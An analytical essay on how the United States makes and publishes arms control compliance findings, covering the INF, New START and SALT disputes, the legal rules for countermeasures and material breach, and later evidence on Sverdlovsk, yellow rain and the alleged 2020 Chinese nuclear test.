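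Each side also suspected the other of using the dispute to gather intelligence. Coats said Russia kept demanding more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation. According to The Drive's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims* (2018), the Russian government accused the United States of inventing the charge to learn more about Russian missiles. Either suspicion could have been correct, and both made it harder to exchange the technical details that might have resolved the argument.

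The State Department partly filled the gap with circumstantial evidence. Its 2019 compliance report, which the Arms Control Association quotes, cited Russia's earlier efforts to escape the treaty, its failure to explain the tests and its general secrecy about the missile as "important context". These facts suggest a motive and make the accusation more believable, but they do not show that the two sets of flights involved one missile.

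The United States had more success with its allies, who could see some of the evidence in confidence. In October 2018 NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said the allies agreed that a Russian violation was "the most plausible assessment". On 4 December their foreign ministers went further, saying they had "concluded" that the 9M729 violated the treaty. Further briefings may have convinced them, but Trump had announced the American withdrawal between the two statements, and some allies may have wanted to avoid a public split with Washington. Their agreement is still some evidence of a violation, because they wanted to preserve the treaty and so had good reason to question a charge that threatened it. But it was not an independent check to the extent that they relied on intelligence the United States had chosen to show them.

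Coats gave the fullest public explanation about six weeks after Trump announced the withdrawal. That was too late to help Russia and the United States reach a settlement, though the explanation could still help justify the decision.

### Research on disclosing violations

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that states often want to reveal intelligence about other states' violations but fear exposing their sources and methods. An international organisation can help if it can analyse and act on secret information without spreading it.

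Carnegie and Carson tested this argument on nuclear proliferation, with new data on intelligence that states had given the IAEA and an analysis of all known proliferation cases. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The arrangement also had drawbacks, because it gave states with good intelligence some quiet leverage and conflicted with the openness that people expect of an international organisation.

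The link with undeclared facilities is harder to interpret than the increase in sharing, because the IAEA also changed in other ways. Notably, its Additional Protocol of 1997 gave inspectors wider access in the countries that accepted it, and that access could also have discouraged secret facilities.

The INF Treaty had no organisation of this kind. The SVC consisted of the parties, so anything the American delegation gave the commission went directly to the Russian delegation. NATO could keep secrets and served as a substitute audience, but all its members were American allies and it had no role in the treaty.

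Governments have reasons besides protecting sources to stay silent about violations. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson question the common belief that exposing violations strengthens international rules, and describe two ways it can weaken them. Under the "pessimism mechanism", a government that learns many others are breaking a rule expects less disgrace for breaking it too. Under the "threat mechanism", a government that learns a particular violation endangers its security breaks the rule to defend itself.

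Their formal model has three states: a possible violator (A), an enforcer (E) and another member of the international community (B). The game proceeds as follows:

1. Chance determines whether A would gain a little from a violation, with probability *p*, or a lot, with probability 1 − *p*. A then decides whether to break the rule.
2. If A breaks it, chance determines whether E can inflict a large punishment, with probability *q*, or only a small one, with probability 1 − *q*.
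3. E sees what A has done, but B does not. E decides whether to reveal the violation or conceal it.
4. If E reveals it, A either returns to compliance and E forgives it, or A continues and E punishes it.
5. B decides whether to break the rule itself.

E does better to reveal the violation when it has enough leverage to change A's behaviour. If it lacks that leverage, A's violation will continue either way, and revealing it may provoke B into another. In an early presentation of the work, Carnegie and Carson (2014) reduced this to the prediction that E will conceal a violation only if it expects that A will not comply and that others are likely to react with violations of their own. Otherwise, E will publicise it.

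The presentation proposed to examine 13 cases in which US intelligence knew about a state's credible nuclear weapons programme and the state had not yet openly demonstrated a weapon. In the published article, declassified American documents supported the prediction. US leaders obscured a nuclear programme when they believed that it was irreversible and would lead other states to break the rules. Otherwise they shared what they knew, to reassure other governments or organise punishment. According to the article, frequent concealment can itself damage a treaty, because members lose confidence that anyone is enforcing it.

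Such documents are good evidence of what American leaders feared, and the theory is largely about those leaders' expectations. But the documents can't show that publicity would have led other states to seek nuclear weapons.

The model fits the INF dispute only loosely. The treaty had few parties, and the one most likely to respond to a Russian violation with new missiles was the United States itself. With little risk of imitation by a third state, the model predicts that Washington would publicize the violation even if it had little hope of changing Russia's conduct, and Washington did publicize it in 2014. Concern for sources and methods better explains why the public finding contained so little. The model somewhat resembles the senators' suspicion about the years before 2013, if the administration kept silent to protect another arms control agreement, but the administration would then have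 been hiding the violation from the US Senate rather than from a foreign government.

### New START and the refusal to meet

The New START dispute depended far less on secret evidence, because it concerned events in which both governments took part. As late as June 2020, Ford wrote that every compliance report had found Russia in compliance with the treaty, although the 2020 edition mentioned some "implementation-related questions".

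The two governments stopped on-site inspections in early 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and did not restart them. They were due to discuss the problem in the treaty's joint commission, the BCC, in late 2022, but Russia postponed the session. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in noncompliance for refusing both to allow inspections and to meet in the commission.

This finding didn't expose any American sources, because Russia already knew that it had not admitted inspectors or come to the meeting. Russia could dispute only whether it had a good reason. The finding also treated attendance at the joint commission as a separate obligation. That obligation had little practical effect, since a delegation can attend and still reject everything the other side proposes. But without a meeting, the two sides could not negotiate the terms on which inspectors might return.

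The State Department published the finding in the separate New START report that the Senate required. The department's April 2023 compliance report contained only a paragraph on the treaty, which referred readers to the New START report, so someone who read only the main chapters could have missed the finding.

In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia would "suspend participation" in New START. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), he cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine. These reasons do not suggest that the American finding, issued only weeks earlier, caused the suspension. Russian officials said they would stop exchanging data and holding consultations but would still observe the treaty's main limits, including the cap of 1,550 deployed warheads. The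 State Department called the suspension "legally invalid" and announced countermeasures, which are temporary steps an injured state may take to put pressure on a violator.

The U.S. Department of State listed four countermeasures in the 2025 edition. The United States:

- withheld the data on its forces that it had previously provided twice a year;
- withheld the notifications that the treaty required;
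- stopped facilitating Russian inspections, and revoked the inspectors' visas and their aircraft's diplomatic clearance;
- withheld telemetry from launches of its long-range land-based and submarine-launched missiles.

The department listed these countermeasures in the chapter on American compliance because the United States was no longer doing everything the treaty required. It had reported for 2022 that all American activities were consistent with New START. For 2024 it reported the same "subject to the lawful countermeasures". It said the United States was ready to reverse them if Russia returned to compliance, and had taken none that affected the main limits. The United States also continued to notify Russia of missile launches and major bomber exercises under separate agreements from 1988 and 1989.

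Both governments said they were observing the limits while withholding information that would have helped the other confirm this. They could still count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but satellites could not readily replace the inspections that had checked how many warheads a missile carried. The limit on warheads therefore became harder to verify than the limit on missiles and bombers.

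In September 2025 Putin said that Russia could keep to New START's limits after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump wrote that day that the two countries should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", and his officials called for talks that would include China. On 11 February Russian officials repeated that Russia would observe the old limits for as long as the United States did. If Russia exceeded them, the State Department could not call it a violation under its own definitions, because the limits were no longer part of a binding agreement.

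## What a finding leads to

In January 1961 Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked in *Foreign Affairs* what should happen after one state catches another breaking an arms control agreement. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises his answer. Iklé thought that even near-certain detection would not deter a government that expected to escape or tolerate the response, while most others in the debate at the time were concerned with how to detect violations.

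He had worked out the argument a year earlier in a paper for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), which distinguished four consequences of getting caught:

- the reaction of world opinion;
- the political reaction of the injured country;
- military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement;
- military and political measures that go further than that.

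Iklé expected little from world opinion, partly because people would soon forget a violation. He also thought the injured government might not want to endanger its long-term policies over one violation. He considered restorative measures a weak deterrent, because a violator would gain if undetected and would be no worse off than without the agreement if caught. Punitive measures would deter more, but the injured country would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

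The compliance report comes after detection and before any of these responses, and the US government has to decide separately how to act on its findings.

### What a finding can do in law

A finding does not bind the accused state. It also does not settle what a treaty means, because the other party has an equal right to interpret the text. But the United States can cite a finding to justify several kinds of response, which international law treats differently.

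It can always protest. It can also take unfriendly steps that break no obligation, such as cutting off voluntary aid or limiting diplomatic contacts. Lawyers call this retorsion, and it requires no proof of a violation. A countermeasure does, because it would normally be illegal. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew up conditions for countermeasures in articles on state responsibility, which were annexed to a General Assembly resolution in 2001. According to its commentary, *Countermeasures*, and the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the main conditions are:

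- **Notice.** The injured state must call on the other to comply, announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It may skip the announcement and the offer if it urgently needs to protect its rights.
- **Purpose.** The measure must aim to bring the other state back into compliance and make good the injury, not to punish it.
- **Target.** The measure must be directed only at the responsible state and cannot involve force.
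- **Reversibility.** The injured state should, as far as possible, choose a measure that lets it resume its own obligations later.
- **Proportionality.** The measure must be commensurate with the injury. The United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality* adds that a disproportionate measure could make the injured state responsible for a violation of its own.

The injured state can more easily justify a measure closely related to the obligation the other side broke, although it does not have to suspend that same obligation. Under New START, for example, the United States mostly withheld the kinds of information and access that Russia was withholding.

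The final articles require countermeasures to be reversible only "as far as possible", a looser rule than some lawyers wanted. A United Nations record of the Commission's debate in 2000 cites the International Court of Justice for the view that an irreversible countermeasure is unlawful. That case concerned Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube after Hungary had abandoned a joint dam project, and the court decided it on proportionality without needing to rule on reversibility.

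A government that acts on its own judgment does so "at its own risk," according to the commentary. If the United States had been wrong about Russia's duties under New START, its countermeasures would have violated the treaty. Publishing a finding does not protect a government whose judgment is wrong. In practice the risk was mostly political, because New START gave no court the power to decide who was right.

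### Material breach

A countermeasure leaves the treaty in force. A state that wants to suspend or end a treaty because of a violation relies on a separate rule, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Under Article 60, a breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a bilateral treaty, the other party may then invoke the breach to terminate the treaty or suspend all or part of it, but a finding of material breach does not require it to.

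When one party breaches a treaty with many parties, the others can suspend or terminate the treaty by unanimous agreement. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as breaching a ban on a dangerous weapon easily could.

The convention also requires the complaining state to tell the other parties in writing what it intends to do and why, then normally wait at least three months before acting. If another party objects, the parties must look for a peaceful solution, and after a year without one, either side can request conciliation. But the conciliators can only recommend a settlement, so the parties may still disagree about whether a material breach occurred. While a treaty is suspended, the parties must not obstruct its return to operation.

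None of this requires a published report. The State Department could make the same accusation in a diplomatic note, and a country that publishes no compliance report has the same rights. The report's added effect is mainly domestic, because it gives Congress, officials and the public a text they can cite.

### Reagan's decision to abandon the SALT limits

Article 60 did not apply to SALT II, because the treaty never entered into force. The United States was observing its limits only as a political commitment, under an "interim restraint" policy that depended on Soviet restraint. A finding that the Soviet Union was breaking the terms therefore gave President Reagan sufficient grounds to stop observing the limits.

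President Reagan announced on 27 May 1986 that the United States would no longer base decisions about its strategic forces on the SALT limits. That November, the United States equipped one more bomber with cruise missiles and so exceeded SALT II's limit on such bombers and multiple-warhead missiles.

Graybeal and Krepon (1988), in *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission*, wrote that unresolved compliance problems contributed to the decision. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. Reagan had already found violations of SALT II in two reports by June 1985, but that month he chose to keep observing the limits and retired a missile submarine to stay within them. He had also opposed SALT II before he became president, and the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the United States had ratified it.

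On the other hand, Reagan had called on the Soviet Union in June 1985 to correct its conduct, and that December his administration reported to Congress that the Soviets had not done so. The findings may therefore have helped decide the timing. They certainly made the decision easier to defend, since the administration could present it as a response to Soviet violations and not just as the end of a policy it had never liked.

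In Iklé's terms this was a restorative measure. It gave the United States, and also the Soviet Union, the freedom each would have had without SALT. Some supporters of a stronger military thought the argument about violations was beside the point. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, complained that quibbling over "technical and legalistic trivia" distracted from the condition of American forces after two decades of arms control.

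### How Congress used the findings

Congress used the INF finding more directly. In the December 2014 law, as the notes to the U.S. Code show, it quoted the State Department's July 2014 finding that Russia was violating the treaty. It also quoted a letter from General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted a "strategic response."

Congress responded by declaring that it was in the American interest to keep the treaty in force and bring Russia back into compliance. It then asked the president whether the violation was a material breach, whether the United States should stay in the treaty if the violation continued, and what verification would show that Russia had returned to compliance.

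In the law of December 2017, Congress itself declared a material breach and told the Defense Department to begin developing a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty prohibited. The treaty allowed such research as long as the United States did not produce or flight-test the missile. The program was also a restorative measure, and it was reversible until the first test.

President Obama kept the United States in the treaty after the 2014 finding, and President Trump withdrew on the basis of essentially the same finding, so the finding alone cannot explain the withdrawal. Without it, though, the Trump administration would have found it much harder to justify the withdrawal to Congress and NATO.

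A finding can also have an automatic effect under American law. Within 30 days of each compliance report, the Treasury must name people and companies from any country found not in full compliance, if credible information links them to the violation. With some exceptions, federal agencies may not then buy from them. The statute excludes the United States and any country that the Director of National Intelligence says is cooperating closely with American intelligence. A "compliance concern" would apparently not trigger the ban, because the statute requires a determination of noncompliance. Officials who want to avoid a dispute over contracts therefore have a reason to prefer the weaker term.

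Congress also requires the secretary of defence to tell the president if he or she has substantial reason to believe that a threatening foreign activity not covered in the latest report may be inconsistent with a treaty. The State Department must then arrange a review and send Congress the results within 60 days.

### The Soviet list of 1984

The Soviet government delivered its own accusations to the State Department on 28 January 1984, five days after Reagan's first report. The newspaper Izvestia published them two days later under the title "The United States Is Violating Its International Commitments." McClure counted 20 charges and put them in the Congressional Record with the official American replies and his own hostile comments. The same issue of the Record contains a more balanced memorandum from Claiborne Pell, a Democratic senator. The table lists some of the more specific charges.

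| Soviet charge | American reply | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The United States used shelters over Minuteman silos to hide their conversion for multiple-warhead missiles | The shelters kept out the weather, and it had converted no Minuteman II silos | The shelters did hinder monitoring, but the Soviet side only conjectured that the silos had changed |
| A radar on Shemya Island, Alaska, used parts tested for missile defence | The radar was for verification, which the ABM Treaty allowed | Pell noted that the Soviet Union had apparently accepted this explanation in the 1970s |
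| New Pave Paws early-warning radars could support a nationwide missile defence | They were on the edge of the country and faced outward | Pell wrote that the two under construction in Texas and Georgia did not face exclusively outward |
| Some American nuclear tests exceeded 150 kilotons | None had | The Office of Technology Assessment later found that seismic methods put roughly as many American as Soviet tests over the limit |
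| American tests released radioactive material beyond US borders | There had been a few problems, but only one minor, local release in the past decade | The United States admitted some past difficulty, and the Soviet side had not raised the issue since 1976 |
| The United States was developing two new intercontinental missiles | The second was still on the drawing board | SALT II restricted flight tests, and the treaty would expire before any took place |

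Several other charges concerned general policy, including a claim that the United States was seeking military superiority. The State Department dismissed the whole list as "baseless," but the Pave Paws complaint and the older one about the Minuteman shelters had some technical merit.

The Shemya reply also resembled the Soviet defence of the Krasnoyarsk radar, since each government said that its large radar served a purpose for which the ABM Treaty set no limits on location. Pell pointed out that the treaty had no "type rules", which would have classified a radar by what similar models had done in tests. Without such rules, he thought, the United States had little legal recourse if the Soviet Union denied that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar. The physical evidence was much stronger against Krasnoyarsk than against Shemya, but both governments benefited from the same gap in the treaty.

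The Soviet government also accused the United States of systematically breaking the confidentiality of the SCC. The State Department replied that it was not publishing the commission's proceedings and that press stories did not reflect a change of policy. The reply was consistent with the commission's rules but did not address the Soviet objection to private disputes becoming public accusations.

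By December 1985 Soviet replies had become routine. The official news agency Tass dismissed the nine allegations in Reagan's latest report as "hackneyed inventions" the day before Congress was due to receive it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*.

### Thule, Fylingdales and the INF counter-charges

The Soviet complaint about radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain had a better legal basis than most others on the 1984 list. The United States had early-warning radars at both sites before it signed the ABM Treaty, and in the 1980s it set out to replace them with phased-array models. But neither site is on the edge of American territory, where the treaty required new early-warning radars to be. American officials called the work a modernisation of existing radars, although the treaty had no clear exemption for replacing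 an old early-warning radar abroad with a much more capable one.

The military argument was weaker, because a radar in Greenland or Yorkshire would be poorly placed to guide interceptors over the United States. The Soviet Union had a reasonable complaint based on the wording of the rule, but the United States could argue that the radars did not threaten the rule's purpose.

Russia made three main counter-charges in the INF dispute, and they varied in strength. The first was that the United States used prohibited missiles as targets in missile-defence tests. The treaty expressly allowed each party to launch certain booster rockets for research, so this charge was weak unless the American targets failed to meet the conditions for that exception.

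The second concerned armed drones. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and a large armed drone fits that definition fairly well. The United States replied that, unlike missiles, drones return to base. That distinction is sensible, but it was not in the treaty's definition.

Russia's charge about the MK-41 launcher had the most technical substance. The US Navy uses it on ships to fire several kinds of missile, including the Tomahawk cruise missile. The United States installed a version on land in Romania for missile defence, and Russia said this version could therefore fire prohibited missiles. American officials replied that the system in Romania lacked the necessary software and equipment and had never launched a cruise missile.

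Russia could not check this from outside. A display or inspection might have reassured Russia, but only if the United States had offered to include the electronics as well as the launch tubes. On 18 August 2019, 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from an MK-41. The Defense Department said the launcher was not the system deployed in Romania. The test showed that an MK-41 on land could fire such a missile, but it did not show that the Romanian site had ever been able to.

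The Federation of American Scientists reached a similar overall judgment in 2020, writing that Russia had probably violated the INF Treaty and the United States probably had not. A counter-charge can therefore have some merit without being as strong as the original accusation.

### The United States' judgment of itself

The 2025 edition's finding that the United States met all its obligations is difficult to evaluate because the US government was assessing its own conduct. For New START, this finding also depends on the finding against Russia, because the American countermeasures were lawful only if that finding was right.

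The Federation of American Scientists criticised the 2020 edition for devoting seven pages to Iran's nuclear activities without mentioning the 2015 nuclear agreement, from which Trump had withdrawn in 2018. The omission was hard to reconcile with Secretary of State Pompeo's argument at the time that the United States was still a participant in the agreement and could therefore demand the return of UN sanctions.

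Another of the federation's examples is less convincing. In 1991 and 1992 the American and Soviet (later Russian) presidents pledged to withdraw many short-range nuclear weapons, and in the 2020 edition the department accused Russia of failing to keep part of its pledge. The federation objected that a planned American nuclear cruise missile for ships would break the American pledge. But the missile was only a plan, and the report covers what states did in the past year. However, the department also warned in that edition that Russia might convert a naval cruise missile for use on land, so it did consider possible future conduct in Russia's case.

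The federation objected more broadly that the Trump administration used the report to justify leaving treaties. The administration called its INF withdrawal a "remedy" for Russia's breach, but the withdrawal legally freed Russia to deploy more of the banned missiles. The federation wanted the report to help the parties agree on the state of their obligations and foresee disputes. It feared the report might otherwise contribute to the breakdown of arms control.

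Even a carefully worded report can mislead the public. In April 2020 some news outlets reported that the United States had concluded that China was secretly testing nuclear weapons. *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report* (Loftis, 2020) pointed out that the US report's executive summary had only raised concerns about whether China was meeting the American "zero yield" standard. China and Russia denied the charges and made accusations about the American test programme.

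### The case for publishing findings

Iklé thought that evidence of a violation must seem "authoritative and impartial" to the public, because a democratic government needs public support to sustain a costly response. A private finding cannot build that support. A recurring report also partly addresses his worry about short memories, especially because significant questions must stay in it until the parties resolve them.

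But this benefit depends on credibility, which the government can lose. Roberts wrote that many American allies distrusted US evidence after the Reagan administration failed to convince them of its "yellow rain" allegation, that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using toxins. The Clinton administration later had trouble persuading others about Iranian weapons programmes and about a pharmaceutical plant that it had bombed in Sudan. Roberts added that other governments may find it easier to argue about evidence than to accept the burden of acting on it. Better evidence would not have changed another problem he noted, that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance and East Asian governments took little interest in restoring Iraq's.

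Publication also restricts the government that publishes, which is the stronger argument for it. Once officials put a judgment in writing, outsiders can compare it with later evidence and with what those officials say elsewhere. In 2020 Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy, claimed that Russia was exploiting New START's weak verification rules. The Federation of American Scientists could reply that his own government's report did not support this claim and found Russia in compliance. The Federation used that finding to argue for extending the treaty, and the next administration extended it for five years in early 2021.

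## How findings compare with later and independent evidence

Outsiders can check a few of the accusations in the compliance reports against later evidence or evidence from outside the US government. These cases are not a representative sample, because evidence tended to appear where a government confessed, an official defected or scientists could examine something physical, and because disputed findings attract more research than uncontested ones. They therefore can't be used to estimate the reports' overall accuracy, but they suggest which kinds of accusation are easier to get right.

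### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In a January 1984 finding, which Ford quotes, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive biological warfare programme and of helping to produce, transfer and use toxins and other lethal chemical agents. Later evidence confirmed the first accusation but not the second.

Before 1984, the most visible sign of a programme was an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. US officials believed that spores had escaped from a military laboratory there. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

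Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and said that his institute belonged to a secret weapons programme run through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in more detail. Defectors have reasons to exaggerate, and other specialists have questioned some of Alibek's claims, but both men said that the programme existed. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin told a Russian newspaper that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He had been the region's Communist Party chief when it happened.

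In 1992 and 1993, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, led a team that investigated the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He had earlier considered the Soviet explanation, that contaminated meat was the cause, plausible. The team interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had been in a narrow zone running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died of anthrax along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would not have produced this pattern. The team concluded in *Science* in 1994 that anthrax had escaped from the laboratory through the air.

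The map showed where the anthrax came from but not why the laboratory had it, because a country can also study anthrax to develop vaccines. The defectors and Yeltsin supplied the evidence of an offensive programme. Together, these sources support the 1984 finding about as well as anyone could expect for a secret programme.

They do not show what happened to the programme afterwards, and the State Department's judgments on this have varied. In the 2005 edition, it judged that Russia still had an offensive programme. In the 2010 edition, it reported no sign that Russian research during the period had a prohibited purpose, but called it "unclear" whether Russia had dealt with the weapons programme it inherited. The 2020 executive summary was similar: Russia had acknowledged inheriting the Soviet programme, but the department judged that Russia's annual declarations since 1992 had never satisfactorily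 shown that it had destroyed the programme or converted it to peaceful use.

### Yellow rain

The second accusation began in the late 1970s, when Hmong refugees who had fled from Laos to Thailand described aircraft dropping a yellow substance on their villages, after which people bled, vomited and died. In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin weapons. A laboratory had found trichothecenes, poisons produced by certain moulds, on a leaf and stem from Kampuchea. The following year the State Department attributed more than 10,000 deaths in Laos, Kampuchea and Afghanistan to chemical and toxin attacks by the Soviet Union and its allies.

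Meselson and several colleagues, including the bee specialist Thomas Seeley and the pollen specialist Joan Nowicke, examined samples of the yellow spots. They concluded that the spots were the faeces of wild honeybees, for several reasons:

- The spots consisted largely of pollen from plants that grow in Southeast Asia and that bees visit.
- The pollen grains had lost their protein, as they do when a bee digests them.
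- Neighbouring spots on the same leaf contained different mixtures of pollen, which would be odd if they came from one manufactured batch.
- Some spots contained bee hairs.

In 1984 members of the team went to Thailand and saw colonies of giant Asian honeybees defecate together in flight, leaving a shower of yellow spots. The bees are often too high for people below to notice them. Chinese scientists had already traced a similar shower in Jiangsu province in 1976 to bees.

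Bee faeces explain the spots but not the toxins, so the laboratory results mattered too. Most of the positive results came from very few laboratories. The US Army's laboratory and Britain's Porton Down tested dozens of samples without confirming those results. Julian Robinson, Jeanne Guillemin and Meselson described these negative results in *Foreign Policy* in 1987, using declassified American documents. They also reported that a US government team sent to Thailand to re-interview refugees had found that many of the original accounts were second-hand or inconsistent.

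In defense of the accusation, American officials first suggested that the Soviet Union had mixed pollen into the weapon to help the toxin stick or to produce particles of the right size. This is hard to believe, because the pollen had already been digested. A better defense is that frightened villagers may have collected harmless bee droppings after real attacks. The accusation would then depend on the refugees' injuries and on toxins that some laboratories found in victims' blood and urine. Rebecca Katz and Burton Singer reviewed declassified records in 2007 and concluded that the evidence as a whole supported the claim of attacks.

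The critics answered that mouldy food can contain the same toxins, and that a few positive results mean little if other laboratories cannot reproduce them. In 1982, a United Nations expert group had found the allegations unproven, although it could not dismiss the circumstantial evidence. The wider claim that someone used some toxic chemical in Laos or Kampuchea is still unproven, and the circumstantial evidence for it still cannot be dismissed. The narrower claim that the yellow spots were a Soviet toxin weapon is almost certainly wrong. The US government never formally withdrew the finding.

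### The Chinese test allegation

No permanent international body was monitoring for toxin attacks in 1981, but one now monitors for nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not in force because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. But the treaty's organisation in Vienna (the CTBTO) already runs more than 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests.

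On 6 February 2026 an American under secretary of state told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared for tests with planned yields "in the hundreds of tons", but did not give a yield for the 2020 test (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). Hansler and Atwood, in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, quoted a former senior official who said the government had declassified the information.

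The head of the CTBTO replied the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). He said the monitoring system had recorded nothing at that time that looked like a nuclear test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. He added that the system could detect tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

On 17 February Yeaw, the assistant secretary for arms control, added that a station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a seismic event of magnitude 2.75 at 09:18 GMT. In a second statement the same day, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the system had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so the organisation could not determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

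The Makanchi station belongs to the CTBTO's network, so the US government and the organisation were interpreting signals from the same system. The organisation's first statement was easy to misread as a denial that it had recorded anything. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation did not mention the two events until its second statement. Floyd may have been answering different questions. On 6 February he was responding to reports of tests with yields of hundreds of tonnes, and by 17 February journalists could ask about an exact time.

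Osugi points out that the treaty's protocol also gives member states the final judgment on whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake. The organisation collects and analyses data and helps states interpret them, but it does not rule that a country has conducted a test.

### How an explosion could produce so small a signal

In an ordinary underground test, the device sits close to the rock. The explosion crushes and cracks the rock, which sends strong waves through the ground. In a decoupled test, the device hangs in a large cavity. The pressure spreads over the cavity walls, so the rock cracks less and the waves are weaker. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion would require a cavity about 20 metres in radius. Both the United States and the Soviet Union tested the method in salt.

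The reduction depends on the rock and the shape of the cavity. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences. The largest recorded reduction in that study was a factor of 70, in a salt dome. The study's expected reduction in hard rock was a factor of 20 to 40. Kitov gives a factor of about 5 to 10 for long cavities like tunnels, based on chemical explosions.

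According to Osugi, the Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR estimated that the June 2020 signal corresponded to 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. The table shows the yield that China could have hidden, calculated by multiplying this range by each factor.

| Setting | Reduction in the signal | Possible yield |
|---|---|---|
| No cavity | None | 3–15 tonnes |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5–10 times | 15–150 tonnes |
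| Large cavity in hard rock | 20–40 times | 60–600 tonnes |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 times | 210–1,050 tonnes |

If the event was a nuclear test, its yield could therefore have been anywhere from 3 tonnes to about a kiloton. The American and CTBTO statements can both be true, because a decoupled test of several hundred tonnes could have produced a signal far too weak for the organisation to identify. Its failure to identify a test is therefore not evidence that none took place. Nor is the possibility of decoupling evidence of a test, since a small earthquake would produce the same kind of small, unexplained signal.

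Specialists disagree about the local geology. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite and other rock, which would make the hard-rock factors more relevant. A salt lake on the surface does not show that the salt is thick where China digs its tunnels.

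### Independent analysis of the event

The American case depends on the shape of the seismic signal. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves. Yeaw called the event a "probable explosion" based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes. The Los Angeles Times reported that he said it looked like a single explosion rather than typical mining blasts.

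NORSAR found part of this convincing because the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which can indicate an explosion. But an earthquake sends different amounts of energy in different directions, so it can look like an explosion from a single place. Usable data came from only one station, which the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) puts more than 450 miles from the test site. NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation, and that the data did not locate the event precisely.

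The CTBTO's approximate positions for its two events are about 60 kilometres apart, and both are roughly 100 kilometres or more from the Lop Nur test site. The errors in these positions may be large enough for either event to have occurred at the site. But Yeaw described a single explosion, which leaves the other event unexplained. Steven Gibbons, a seismologist whose comments appear in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, noticed an earlier signal in the trace the US government published. It came from a similar direction about 10 seconds before the main signal, and may be the first of the CTBTO's two events. Gibbons had not published a conclusion.

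Kitov searched for events that the monitoring system had missed. The usual method is to look for a sudden rise in energy above the background noise. Kitov instead compared the records with the waveforms of 76 known events in the region, which can reveal a repeat of one of them even when the signal is very weak. He found 30 events for 21 to 23 June 2020, whereas the organisation's reviewed bulletin listed one. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 06:00 and 15:00, which suggested to him that most came from mining and other industry.

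The disputed signal falls within those hours, but that is weak evidence about any one event, and Kitov does not single it out. His results were generated automatically, and no analyst has reviewed them. The method also works best near places with known activity, so it could miss an explosion in a new cavity. The results do show that many small events in the region are missing from the bulletin, so the event of 22 June was less unusual than it might seem.

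Satellite images did not help much. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They acknowledge that China could have used another part of the site, or that an underground test might have left nothing visible. Nobody has announced finding radioactive material from a test, which would have been the best evidence, but a deep, well-sealed test may release none.

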